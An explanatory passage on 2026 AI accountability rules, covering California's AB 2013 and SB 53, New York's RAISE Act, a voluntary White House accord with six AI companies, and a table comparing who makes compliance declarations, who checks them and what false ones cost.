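Two California laws on AI developers took effect in January 2026. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and forbids materially false statements about them. A similar New York law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

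SB 53 does not require an outside audit. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required one every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. In 2026, Illinois SB 315 brought outside auditors into state AI legislation, and on 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

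An outside audit is better than a company's own word, but it raises the same questions as SOC 2. If each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, it can look for a lenient one. An audit of a company's controls also doesn't identify any file, so auditors should name the root digest of each model they examined.

### Who declares what, and what a false declaration costs

The table gives the maximum penalties. For fines based on turnover, the higher amount generally applies, with lower limits for some small companies.

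| Declaration | Who declares | To whom | Who may check | What a false declaration can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | The company's management, with an accounting firm's opinion | Customers, usually in confidence | State boards and peer reviewers, for the accounting firm; customers, by asking for evidence | Lawsuits, and the accounting firm's licence |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | Anyone | The accreditation body, if there is one | The certificate, and the certifier's accreditation |
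| CISA form, where an agency still uses it | The software producer | The federal agency | The agency | Up to five years in prison for a knowingly false statement; triple damages under the False Claims Act |
| AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII | The model provider | Companies that build on the model | The European Commission; those companies can complain to it | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
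| AI Act, Article 25 agreement | The component supplier | The provider of the high-risk system | The provider, within the terms of the agreement | Mainly damages for breach of contract |
| Cyber Resilience Act documents | The manufacturer | Market surveillance authorities | The same authorities | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover for breaking the main duties; €5 million or 1% for misleading an authority |
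| California SB 53 statements | The largest AI developers | The public | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | The US government and the public | The external auditor | No legal penalty |
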